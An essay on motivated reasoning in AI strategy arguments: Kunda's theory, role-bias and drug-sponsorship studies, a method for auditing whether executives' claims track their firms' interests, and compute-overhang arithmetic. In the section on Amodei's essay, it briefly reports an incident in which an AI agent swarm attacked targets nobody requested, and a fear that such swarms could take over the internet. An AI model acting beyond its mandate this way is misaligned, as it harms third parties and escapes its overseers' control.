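# Motivated reasoning in AI strategy: when arguments favor the arguer's own institution

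## What motivated reasoning is and how an employer's interests shape judgment

Motivated reasoning occurs when wanting to reach a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks and weighs evidence, usually without the person noticing. Psychologists have looked for it among football fans, voters, law students and negotiators. It matters in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) because governments and the public take advice both from people who work for companies that sell the technology and from people who work for organizations that raise money by warning about it. The first group includes many of the people who know AI best, and the second includes many of their sharpest critics.

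Much of that advice concerns AI macrostrategy, which is reasoning about the largest choices in AI development, such as how fast to go, who should lead and whether to slow down. According to the macrostrategy entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered the wider field, which deals with how present actions may influence humanity's long-term future. Will MacAskill and three cofounders describe their research group as an AI macrostrategy group in its launch post, *Forethought*. *Macrostrategy research*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated research of this kind. Executives and policy staff at AI companies also reason about these choices in essays, testimony and interviews, and they are better placed to act on their conclusions.

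Four macrostrategic claims come up repeatedly in defense of continued development:

- The overhang claim is that a pause would store up danger, because computing power would go on accumulating and capability could jump once developers used it for training.
- The race claim is that rivals will build the technology anyway, so one developer's restraint gains little.
- The frontier claim is that good safety work needs the most capable models, so an organization that cares about safety has to build them.
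- The takeoff claim is that gradual progress with frequent releases is safest, because society can adapt at each step.

OpenAI's leaders have made all four claims. Anthropic is the best-known advocate of the frontier claim, and its leaders also rely on the race claim, as do Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges businesses to use its models. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and programmers who pay to use Claude. Meta depends on advertising, and Nvidia sells the processors that others use to train and run AI. If governments accepted the four claims, all of these companies could carry on much as before. Each claim is therefore a convenient conclusion for them, meaning one that recommends what the arguer's organization already does or would profit from doing. Critics have convenient conclusions too. Groups that campaign for a pause depend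 largely on donors who are worried about AI, so a finding that the danger is small would hurt these groups. A statement against interest is the opposite of a convenient conclusion, because the speaker's organization would lose money, influence or freedom of action if others accepted it.

Discussions of the four claims use several terms. The frontier is the most capable models at a given time and the few organizations that build them. Compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody yet uses for the largest training runs. Since late 2025 OpenAI has used a similar phrase, capability overhang, for the gap between what models can do and what people and countries get from them. Race dynamics are the pressure each developer feels to move faster or take more risk because rivals might get ahead. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Timelines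 are estimates of when AI of a stated level will arrive.

### Kunda's account

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's review of the research, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). The idea was in doubt when she wrote it. Critics in the 1970s had pointed out that every experiment on self-serving belief could also be explained without motives. People might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. Kunda responded by explaining how a motive could influence people's reasoning.

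Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with directional goals cannot believe whatever they like, because they also want to be rational. They try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, searching memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion and combining what they find into new supporting beliefs. They accept the conclusion if they find enough support, and often give it up if they do not. The search is biased, but people do not notice that they have retrieved only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had had a different goal. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result.

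Suppose a policy analyst at an AI company considers whether an international pause could work. The analyst quickly thinks of arms-control treaties that states broke, and uses them to build a respectable argument that a pause would fail. An analyst at a group that campaigns for a pause thinks first of the treaties that held. Both cite real history and sincerely believe what they argue.

On this account, people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits," and that extent depends on the subject. An engineer who wants a bridge to be strong enough still has to run a load test. Macrostrategy has few comparable tests. As 80,000 Hours concedes, the systems and political dynamics in question often do not exist yet, which makes it hard to check whether a conclusion is correct. When evidence is sparse and many arguments are defensible, a directional goal can strongly influence what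 people conclude.

Wanting to be accurate helps people reason better, within limits. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others thought more carefully and were less prone to several biases. Telling people this after they had seen the evidence had no effect. Trying harder also did not help people who lacked a better method of reasoning or trusted a faulty one.

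### Lying, selection and beliefs that came first

Motivated reasoners believe what they are claiming, unlike liars, who know the claim is false or at least don't believe it. People who know AI executives personally often vouch for their sincerity, and they may well be right, but sincerity is only evidence that the executives aren't lying.

People's beliefs can also match their employer's interests without any distortion of judgment, because people choose jobs that fit what they already believe. People who think that AI will cure diseases and that rivals would be worse stewards of it apply to AI companies, while people who think that AI may kill everyone apply to groups that want to stop it. A survey that found company staff more optimistic than outsiders would therefore show little about motivated reasoning, since this selection effect alone would produce the same result.

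In the extreme case, the belief led people to found the organization. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and their views about safety and the power of larger models came before Anthropic had any revenue. That revenue therefore cannot explain where the views came from, though the founders had already been working for an AI developer. It could still explain why the views last. When the evidence turns against a belief, someone whose company, colleagues and fortune depend on it has more reason to keep looking for a reply than someone with nothing at stake, who may drop it.

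### What an organization adds

Kunda's account concerns a single mind. An organization adds pressures of its own, and some of them work even if every member reasons well.

Hiring and turnover leave a frontier AI company staffed mostly by people who think it should build frontier AI. Few people who object to this work apply for the jobs, interviewers tend to like candidates who share the company's mission, and employees who change their minds tend to leave. Those who remain hear capable colleagues agree with them and can easily mistake this for independent confirmation.

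Equity gives employees a personal stake, because their shares are worth more if the company is allowed to keep training and selling models. Kunda defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of the reasoning, which includes wanting one's shares to rise. But money may not be the strongest motive. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of open questions in the field, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) consider it plausible that a challenge to a belief provokes more motivated reasoning the more central the belief is to a person's identity. They leave open whether material incentives work separately or only through identity. If identity accounts for most of the effect, unpaid activists and nonprofit researchers on modest salaries are as prone to motivated reasoning as engineers with stock, since all of them want to believe that their work does good.

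An employee's social circle affects how well they have to justify a conclusion. An argument must be fairly good to persuade a dispassionate observer, but a weaker one will do if everyone in the circle already agrees.

Finally, an organization decides what to publish. A company whose staff write ten honest analyses of a proposed regulation can release only the four that favor its position. Outside readers then see a slanted sample, even though every author was sincere and careful. Advocacy groups face the same choice with their own reports.

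### When chance assigns the side

Experiments avoid selection by assigning people to sides at random. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They randomly assigned each student to be either the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. A judge had read the same file and awarded $30,560, but the students did not know this. Before negotiating a settlement, each student guessed the judge's award and could earn money or points toward a grade for a close guess.

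In the 26 pairs that followed the ordinary procedure, plaintiffs' guesses of the award averaged $21,783 more than defendants'. That gap is about 70 percent of the award, even though both sides had identical information and a reward for accuracy. In the other 23 pairs, the students first listed the weaknesses of their own case, which removed most of the gap. The error also cost the students simulated money. Across the experiment, guesses had differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. In earlier work, the same researchers had told disputants about the bias, but this made no difference. The disputants expected the bias in their opponents and thought themselves immune.

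Another version of the experiment, from 1995, tested when the bias enters. One group learned their roles before reading the file, while the other read the file and made their guesses first, then learned their roles just before negotiating (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). If a role distorts how people read evidence, those who know their role from the start should disagree more and settle less, and they did settle less. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when roles came first. They consider the replication a success, but the effect was so much smaller that their Bayesian analysis shifted most of the credibility to a model with no effect. The direction of the finding seems fairly reliable, but the dollar figures from the 1990s are a poor guide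 to its usual size.

An assigned role can bias judgment even when no money is involved. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 law students argued a mock Supreme Court case on insider trading as a classroom exercise, with sides assigned essentially at random. After 40 minutes or less with the case, over 50 percent of those who spoke for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with under 20 percent of those who spoke for the respondent. Students who played judges fell in between. A reminder to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

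Spamann avoids the term motivated reasoning for this result. Earlier research had found that such bias persists after the role ends, when the person no longer has a motive to favor a side, so the cause may be a tendency to fit the evidence into one coherent story and then keep that story. The cause matters little to a reader of corporate arguments, since the prediction is skewed either way. But the bias's persistence suggests that people who leave an AI company or an advocacy group may remain biased.

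The gap between the two sides shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one, and the other may be about right. The same is true when AI companies and their critics disagree. The experiments also took place over an hour in a classroom, whereas a career lasts years. Practicing lawyers do predict better outcomes for their own side than the facts warrant, but, as Spamann notes, they had some choice about which side to work for, and employees of AI companies had at least as much.

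### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on what happens when an organization pays for research on its own product. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) is a systematic review of 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies with other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

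Sponsored studies reported results favorable to the product more often than independent ones, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favored a product, about 63 or 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The ratio for favorable overall conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. More recent figures are consistent with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favored the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92 percent), compared with about 80 percent of 106 trials with mixed funding.

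The Cochrane reviewers found sponsored trials no worse on the usual checks, such as how researchers allocated patients to treatments, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment, so sloppy methods do not explain the difference. A company can tilt the outcome before the trial, by its choice of rival drug, dose or question, or afterward, by its choice of what to publish. There may also be an innocent explanation, which is that companies pay mainly for trials of products they have good reason to think will work. That would make both results and conclusions favorable. But in six of the papers, conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83), which suggests that bias enters when people interpret their own data.

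Sponsors were not randomly assigned, so the review cannot isolate the effect of motive as the role experiments do. It does show that whole organizations, even with trained scientists and formal protocols, tend to publish results that favor their products. Macrostrategy has no protocols, blinding or control groups. An AI company's essay arguing that a pause would fail, or a campaign group's essay arguing that it would succeed, therefore goes through fewer checks than a drug trial.

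### The objection from prior beliefs

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) revives the criticism that Kunda set out to answer and makes it more precise. It examines the two standard experiments on political bias. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but switch its result, so that it suits one party or the other. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile party. These changes affect whether people welcome the information, but they also affect how well it fits what people already believe, or how far they have reason to trust its source. A skeptical response may therefore be ordinary inference rather than motivated reasoning.

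A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and a consistent reasoner multiplies by it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a new study supports the claim that a pause would backfire, with a likelihood ratio of 2. An analyst who started at odds of 4 to 1 updates without bias to 8 to 1. A second analyst started at even odds but wants the claim to be true, treats the study as if its ratio were 8, and also ends at 8 to 1. An outsider who sees only their final odds cannot tell which of them overweighted the study. Knowing their starting odds would not show that the first analyst is unbiased, because earlier wishful thinking may have produced the 4 to 1.

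To separate the two, a study has to vary the motive and hold the information fixed. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied when people learned which side they were on. If people receive the same facts, the order should not affect their conclusions, just as the order of multiplication does not affect the product. The first study, on American ballot propositions, varied which party appeared to endorse a measure. Endorsements from a participant's own party had a large effect on voting intentions, but the effect was no larger when the endorsement came first, so there was no sign of motivated reasoning. In the second study, participants were told to argue for or against a measure. Among those who learned their side after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the measure were about 7 percent more likely to support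 it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 percent.

That is a substantial concession to Tappin and colleagues, since party loyalty alone, the textbook case of motivated reasoning, had no detectable effect. It is less reassuring for AI macrostrategy, where the most influential people argue for a living. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to the bias than ordinary voters. By the same logic, a company's chief executive or a campaign's spokesperson has more reason to worry about it than an engineer who merely works at the company.

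A 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, described by Hutmacher and colleagues, measured belief and desire separately by asking participants whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of a fictitious study, some knowing its result and some not. Both beliefs and desires contributed to biased ratings. Hutmacher and colleagues add that it can be rational to scrutinize unwelcome evidence more harshly, provided the person's earlier beliefs were based on good evidence.

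Nobody can randomly assign AI researchers to employers, but weaker versions of these tests are possible. Dated writings can show whether someone adopted a view before or after joining a company, although a new employee may also have learned something true there. Reviewers can judge the methods of a study on, say, the effects of a pause before they see its results. A company can ask for written assessments of a plan before and after its leaders announce which plan they prefer. If the later assessments consistently rate the leaders' choice higher, and nothing else has changed, prior beliefs are a poor explanation for the difference.

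## How to test whether a strategic claim follows its author's interests

Anyone can compare a published claim with the public record of the organization behind it. It works best to write the claim down precisely, then ask five questions about it, and only then decide how much to trust the claimant's word. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a good practice case. It calls on AI companies to slow down, which could serve Anthropic's interests if the company would be ahead when everyone slowed, even though the call appears to go against them.

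### Writing the claim down

"We must slow the pace" is a recommendation, and no observation could show it to be false. It rests on claims of fact that could turn out false, and Amodei makes at least three of them:

- AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI.
- Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Amodei is thinking of a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack, and imagines a more capable swarm behaving as badly.
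- An extra year or two, if developers spent it on making models safe, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

These claims still need to be more precise. "Drastically faster" needs a measure, and "could" needs a probability, because almost any statement about what could happen in a year is compatible with nothing happening. An auditor who supplies the missing numbers should say so and should choose a version that the author would accept, since a caricature is too easy to refute.

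The recommendation calls for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits on speed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. People can accept all the facts and still reject it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes two alternatives. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause, while David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, has promoted the argument that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Separating the facts from the recommendation also helps because an interest may distort only one of them. For example, a chief executive can describe a danger accurately and still prefer the remedy that costs the company least.

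### The five questions

1. Does the recommendation match what the organization already does?
2. Which came first, the belief or the conduct?
3. Did the claim change when the interest changed?
4. Who without the interest agrees?
5. Does the organization accept the claim's costly implications?

It is a warning sign when a proposal matches what its author's organization already does. If it doesn't, and the organization wouldn't gain in some other way, there is little to investigate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, finds a close match, arguing that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei wants the government to mandate testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Rules on testing would indeed change little at Anthropic, but giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee was a new commitment, and a limit on the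 speed of progress would restrain the company's main business. Because the match varies across the plan, the auditor should record for each part whether it matches existing conduct.

To find out whether belief or conduct came first, the auditor needs dated documents, because people tend to remember their motives as better than they were. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed, and a paper from that year supports this. But the documents must date the specific claim being tested, and the paper does not show when he came to believe that a careful company at the front of the field makes everyone safer, or that the field should slow down. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, is skeptical of such histories in general. Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*,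 thinks that many, perhaps most, of the people who say they reached a conclusion in good faith and only then committed themselves to it are mistaken, though it is hard to tell which.

A change of mind is most informative when the evidence and the author's interests point in different directions. In Amodei's case they moved together. He writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he had new evidence from the acceleration and the Hugging Face incident. But Anthropic's position had also changed. In 2023 it was a challenger that had only just released its first commercial model, and a pause would have kept it in that position. By September 2026 a slowdown might have preserved its lead. The record so far doesn't show whether the evidence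 or Anthropic's interests changed his mind. If Anthropic fell behind and its leaders still argued for limits, that would support the explanation that the evidence did.

The reverse pattern, in which the reasons change but the recommendation doesn't, is also worth checking for. Lewis calls this a lack of belief propagation, where a person accepts an important new consideration but keeps closely related conclusions and supports them with new arguments. Suppose a company opposes a licensing law because its models are too weak to be dangerous, and three years later opposes the same law because its models are too important to national security to delay. Each argument might be sound, but the sequence suggests that the company's opposition came before its arguments.

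An auditor looking for disinterested agreement has to ask which interest the supporters lack. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's position within nine hours. They compete with Anthropic, so their support counts against the suspicion that the plan helps Anthropic alone. But they share its interest in avoiding harsher rules, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to escape a crackdown on somebody else's terms. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. These employees work for the same companies and often own shares in them. Karpf has no such stake. He agrees emphatically that a commercial race makes AI's risks worse, but rejects the idea that the industry should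 design its own oversight. An auditor therefore has to record his view of the premise separately from his view of the recommendation.

People with no stake in a claim often know less about it, so insiders can reply that they favor the conclusion because they have seen things outsiders have not. Lewis suggests that if insiders do know more, they should also do better on related questions, for example by anticipating where expert opinion later moves. He also suggests looking at which way well-informed people move between camps, but shows how this can mislead. He had the impression that more people moved from global poverty work to work on the far future than the other way. That might be because the arguments for the far future are better, or only because poverty charities are more famous, so people come across them first. Likewise, if more people left AI companies for campaign groups than the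 reverse, the reason could be that the companies employ far more people.

The auditor should work out what the claim would require the organization to sacrifice before looking at what it did. Otherwise, almost any conduct can be made to fit the verdict. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, adding that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an industry's attempt to shape the rules in its own favor. But Amodei's claim does not clearly imply that Anthropic should slow down alone, since a single company that did so might lose its place without making anyone safer. The claim does imply that Anthropic should let inspectors in, disclose its own failures and support laws that would bind it, even when they hurt it. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so it has acted on the first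 of these. He also writes that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and an auditor would want dates and amounts. Karpf thinks Anthropic's planned share sale reveals the limits of Amodei's concern. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That contrast is awkward for Anthropic, though a company can have other reasons to postpone a share sale.

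### What the answers are worth

Suppose a reader thinks a claim equally likely to be true or false, and then hears someone assert it. The new probability depends on how likely the person was to say this in either case:

probability that the claim is true = P(assertion if true) ÷ [P(assertion if true) + P(assertion if false)]

The table applies the formula to three kinds of source. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI companies.

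| Source | P(assertion if true) | P(assertion if false) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| Interested, making a convenient claim | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 1.3 | about 56% |
| Interested, speaking against its interest | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | about 94% |

An interested source would probably make a convenient claim even if it were false, so hearing the claim raises a reader's confidence in it only from 50 to 56 percent. The same source seldom makes statements that damage its own interests, even true ones, but it makes false ones so rarely that a damaging statement is strong evidence.

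A company's silence is also evidence. If a company doesn't make a claim that it would gain from making, the probability drops to 25 percent (second row). If it doesn't admit something embarrassing, the probability drops only to about 42 percent (third row), because the company would probably have kept quiet anyway.

Repetition of a claim by people with the same interest adds less evidence than it seems to. Four interested sources would together raise the probability to about 73 percent, less than one neutral source would, and only if they reached their views independently. One neutral and one interested source who agree independently would raise it to about 84 percent.

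The five questions help the reader choose the inputs. A recommendation that matches what the organization already does is a reason to use the second row. Evidence that someone held the belief before profiting from it lowers the 0.7, as does a real sacrifice the organization has made. If the claim changed with the interest, without new evidence, the 0.7 should rise toward 0.9, where the assertion is no evidence about whether the claim is true. Agreement from a disinterested person provides a separate likelihood ratio to multiply by.

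The 94 percent depends on the 0.02, and therefore on the statement really being against the speaker's interest. If some hidden benefit raised that figure to 0.2, the result would fall to 60 percent. Readers of Amodei's call for a slowdown disagree about whether it goes against his interest. Karpf doubts that anyone can read the essay neutrally, because people see responsible leadership or salesmanship depending on whether they already trust Amodei. It helps to consider each sentence separately. Amodei gains little on either view by disclosing that less severe incidents of the same kind happened at Anthropic. In his second essay, he writes that Anthropic's strategy works better for the company in the lead, a claim that suits a company in the lead, but in the same sentence he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field," which is an inconvenient point for such a company.

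### The genetic fallacy

A claim that serves its author's interests can still be true. Even in the second row, the probability rises a little. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, a term that the Blog of the APA's *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) traces to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. The blog's example is the argument that smoking bans are wrong because Nazi Germany had them. The evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming regardless of what the Nazis did. When the suspect origin is self-interest, logicians call the fallacy a circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates it with industrialists whose studies find that their factories' pollution is within the law, studies that may be sound even though they serve the industrialists.

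*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) explains that a bad origin can leave a belief without support but doesn't by itself show that the belief is false. An answer from a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random replies, has no support but may well be right. Inferring that it is false would require a process that produces falsehoods more often than truths. Wishful thinking is unreliable but not reliably wrong, so it can bring the likelihood ratio in the table down to 1. Only a source that asserted a claim more often when it was false than when it was true could push the ratio lower.

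Klement applies the same reasoning to people who argue against their interest. If a politician's position on gun control loses her donations, that doesn't make it right, just as taking a position to win an election doesn't make it wrong. Her sacrifice shows that she is sincere, but it is evidence for her position only as far as she is able to know whether it is true. The third row of the table therefore applies only to subjects the speaker knows about. Amodei can know what happened in Anthropic's own tests, so his admission about incidents there deserves great weight, but he has no comparable access to the Chinese government's intentions.

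The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony, where the origin matters, from argument, where the reader can examine the premises and the logic. Amodei supports embedded evaluators with a precedent, the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that monitoring does not work without such a requirement. A reader can check both statements against the history of banking without knowing who profits from either. But many claims about AI rest on unpublished results or private judgment. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Genetic Fallacy* compares this situation to taking advice from the chess computer Deep Blue. People who cannot search the game tree themselves trust the recommended move because they understand the program that searches it. Readers who cannot see the evidence for a claim must likewise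 judge it mostly by how reliable its source is.

When an argument appeals to its own origin, it is fair to question that origin in reply. For example, someone might say that nearly all the people who build frontier models think a pause would fail, and that the best explanation is that they are right. Klement regards this form of argument as legitimate, but anyone who uses it has to address rival explanations for the agreement, such as salaries, shares and hiring.

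An author's interests can also mislead a reader who checks every step. Lewis gives the example of a Christian apologist who argues for God's existence. Each of her arguments may survive scrutiny, but she chose which ones to present, so together they are a poor guide to the overall balance of arguments. A reader of a company's policy paper has the same problem, and has to look for what the paper omits as well as check what it includes.

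### Suspicious convergence

Lewis explains in his essay why we should be suspicious when a recommendation matches the interests of the person making it. He imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says that donating to the opera is best for that too.

It would be surprising if the same option were best for both the arts and welfare. Suppose someone scores 20 options on each. If the two scores are unrelated, the best option for the arts has a 1 in 20 chance of also being best for welfare. The scores are usually related, so the best option for the arts will probably be better than average for welfare, but it is still unlikely to be the best. One reason is that trade-offs appear at the extremes. In the general population, people who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite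 athletes train for one at the expense of the other. The other reason is chance, since many options are nearly as good for the arts as the opera, and one of them will probably have some other quality that puts it first for welfare. If Oliver concludes that the opera is best for both, his enthusiasm for opera is a more likely explanation than a real coincidence.

The coincidence is less surprising if there are few options, if the two scores are closely related, or if a few options are far better than the rest. It is also less surprising when the claim is modest. Lewis finds it believable that a vegan diet is best for animals and generally better for the environment and health, but is suspicious of the claim that it is also best for the environment, health and taste. Similarly, it would not be surprising if a profitable AI company did some good for safety, but it would be if the most profitable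 strategy were also the safest.

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." This one policy would serve three goals, which is the pattern that worried Lewis. But Amodei also supplies a mechanism. If every company slows down equally, none loses its place. A stated mechanism lets readers investigate a claim instead of only suspecting it, in this case by asking whether an equal slowdown is achievable and who would verify it.

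Lewis also noticed that such arguments tend to stop before comparing the old cause with its competitors. Someone who has long supported one cause becomes convinced that another goal matters more, points out that the old cause helps with the new goal too, and remarks that direct work on the new goal is speculative. An auditor can look for the same gap in a company's paper. If the company argues that its large models help safety research, the auditor can check whether it compared them with what the same money would achieve if spent another way.

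The suspicion is misplaced when people chose what to do by looking for the best way to reach the goal. Someone who searched for the charity that saves the most lives and then took a job there will naturally recommend their employer. Lewis accepts that such a search is much better evidence than a benefit discovered afterward, so the auditor needs dates that show whether the search came before the choice.

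### How audits go wrong

An auditor with enough essays and interviews to choose from can make almost anyone look opportunistic. Amodei's September essay explained that pacing did not mean halting. An auditor who leaves that out and quotes only "We must slow the pace" beside his November statement that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" can make him seem to have retreated within two months. In a finished audit, selected quotations appear as short fragments, often undated, that all support the same conclusion, with no account of how the auditor found them. Auditors can guard against this by stating a search rule in advance, such as including everything the chief executive published about slowing down between two dates.

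Another common mistake is to assume that everyone at a company holds the same view. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher who personally puts the risk of human extinction above 10 percent within a decade and sees no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amodei writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small." They may disagree about the risks, or only about whether anyone is making the right choices, but neither person is being inconsistent. Attributing a company's view to each of its employees is the fallacy of division, and attributing an employee's view to the company is the fallacy of composition. One sign of this mistake in an audit is a charge of inconsistency based on statements by different people, usually introduced with "Anthropic believes" or "OpenAI believes." The auditor should record who made each statement,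 their role and the date, and reserve the phrase "the company's position" for official policies and for what its leaders say on its behalf.

An audit of a strategic claim is flawed if its conclusion depends on guesses about what someone secretly wants. A reader can test for this by crossing out those guesses and checking whether the conclusion still holds. For example, Karpf quotes a writer, SE Gyges, on METR, the organization that Amodei suggests as an evaluator. Gyges says that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. These objections are serious, and a reader can check them. Gyges adds that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. But the objections would be just as serious if Amodei had the best intentions, and Karpf grants that Amodei believes what he says. If Kunda is right that motivated reasoners do not notice their bias,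 Amodei's own account could not settle what his motives are.

Auditors also mistake hypocrisy for error, a fallacy logicians call tu quoque. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a neighbor recommends regular exercise but never exercises, and the advice is still good. If Anthropic goes public on schedule while its chief executive warns of catastrophe, readers have a reason to give less weight to his word about how urgent the danger is, but no evidence about whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet. An audit makes this mistake when it labels a claim "false" or "refuted" based only on the organization's conduct. Conduct alone can justify at most a verdict such as "weak testimony, premise unresolved."

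The last failure is to test only opponents' claims. Lewis warns that accusations of bias invite counteraccusations, because almost anyone has something that might bias them, and safety groups have interests of their own. If an auditor would have called a claim convenient whatever the record contained, the finding has a likelihood ratio of 1 and readers can ignore it. Such audits draw all their claims from one side and omit who pays the auditor and what the auditor argued before. A simple remedy is to test at least one claim the auditor agrees with and publish that result with the others. Lewis does something similar when he admits that he made the same suspicious arguments on behalf of global poverty charities, and that he is fairly confident his decision to stay in medicine did not really depend on the merits.

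## The argument that delay builds up an overhang

The claim that a pause would build up danger is largely arithmetic, so a reader can work out when it would be true before asking who benefits.

### How a pause could lead to a jump

Suppose the computing power available for AI grows fourfold a year, and the largest training run so far used 1 unit of it. Governments then ban larger runs for two years but leave chip factories and data centers alone. When the ban ends, developers have 4 × 4 = 16 times as much computing power as when it began, so the largest run could jump from 1 unit to 16. Without the ban, someone would have trained a 4-unit model in between, and researchers and regulators would have had about a year to study it.

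Fourfold growth is a reasonable figure. Gan (2026) assumes the same growth in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI regulation, and cites an estimate that the computing power used for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

The jump only takes developers back to where they would have been anyway. Unless the ban speeds up chip production or research, AI is never more capable than it would have been on the same date without the ban. Someone who opposes a pause on these grounds therefore has to believe that a rapid catch-up does more harm than the extra time does good. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* objects that people who cite overhangs often don't make clear whether they think a pause does net harm or only helps less than a naive estimate suggests. The example supports the weaker claim, but showing net harm requires a further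 argument about how people would use the extra time.

The figure of 16 also depends on what happens during the ban. If computing power grows by a factor of g each year, better algorithms multiply what developers get from each chip by a factor of a, and the ban lasts T years, then

possible jump = (g × a)^T

| During a two-year ban | g | a | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips accumulate as before | 4 | 1 | 16 |
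| Investment in chips falls | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| The stock of chips stops growing | 1 | 1 | 1 (none) |
| Chips accumulate and algorithms improve | 4 | 2 | 64 |
| Investment falls but algorithms improve | 2 | 2 | 16 |

A sharp fall in chip investment removes most of the jump. Better algorithms increase the jump and can make up for the missing chips, as the last row shows, although a ban on large runs would also slow any research that depends on such runs. In a reply to *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, one reader assumes three new generations of chips in three years, each four times as good as the last, so a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after the pause.

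The conclusion also fails if governments lift the limit gradually. If, after the ban, they let the largest run grow fourfold each year, progress resumes at its old pace, two years late, without a jump. If they allow eightfold growth each year, developers need four years to catch up. In the meantime, the spare chips can do other work. In Gan's model, a company that starts a year late can follow the original development path while spending one eighth of its computing power on capability research instead of half. If it puts the computing power it saves into safety research, the accumulated chips make the delay safer. The model's inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a group that advocates a slowdown, so its estimates of risk deserve the same scrutiny as a company's, but the point about spare chips follows from the growth in computing power alone.

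Developers might also be unable to use everything they are allowed to use. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* expects that a company that stopped and restarted would fall somewhere between resuming its old rate of growth and catching up with the old trend. The research group Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center one to two years, and building a cutting-edge chip factory four to five. A large jump right after a ban is therefore possible only if somebody kept building during the ban.

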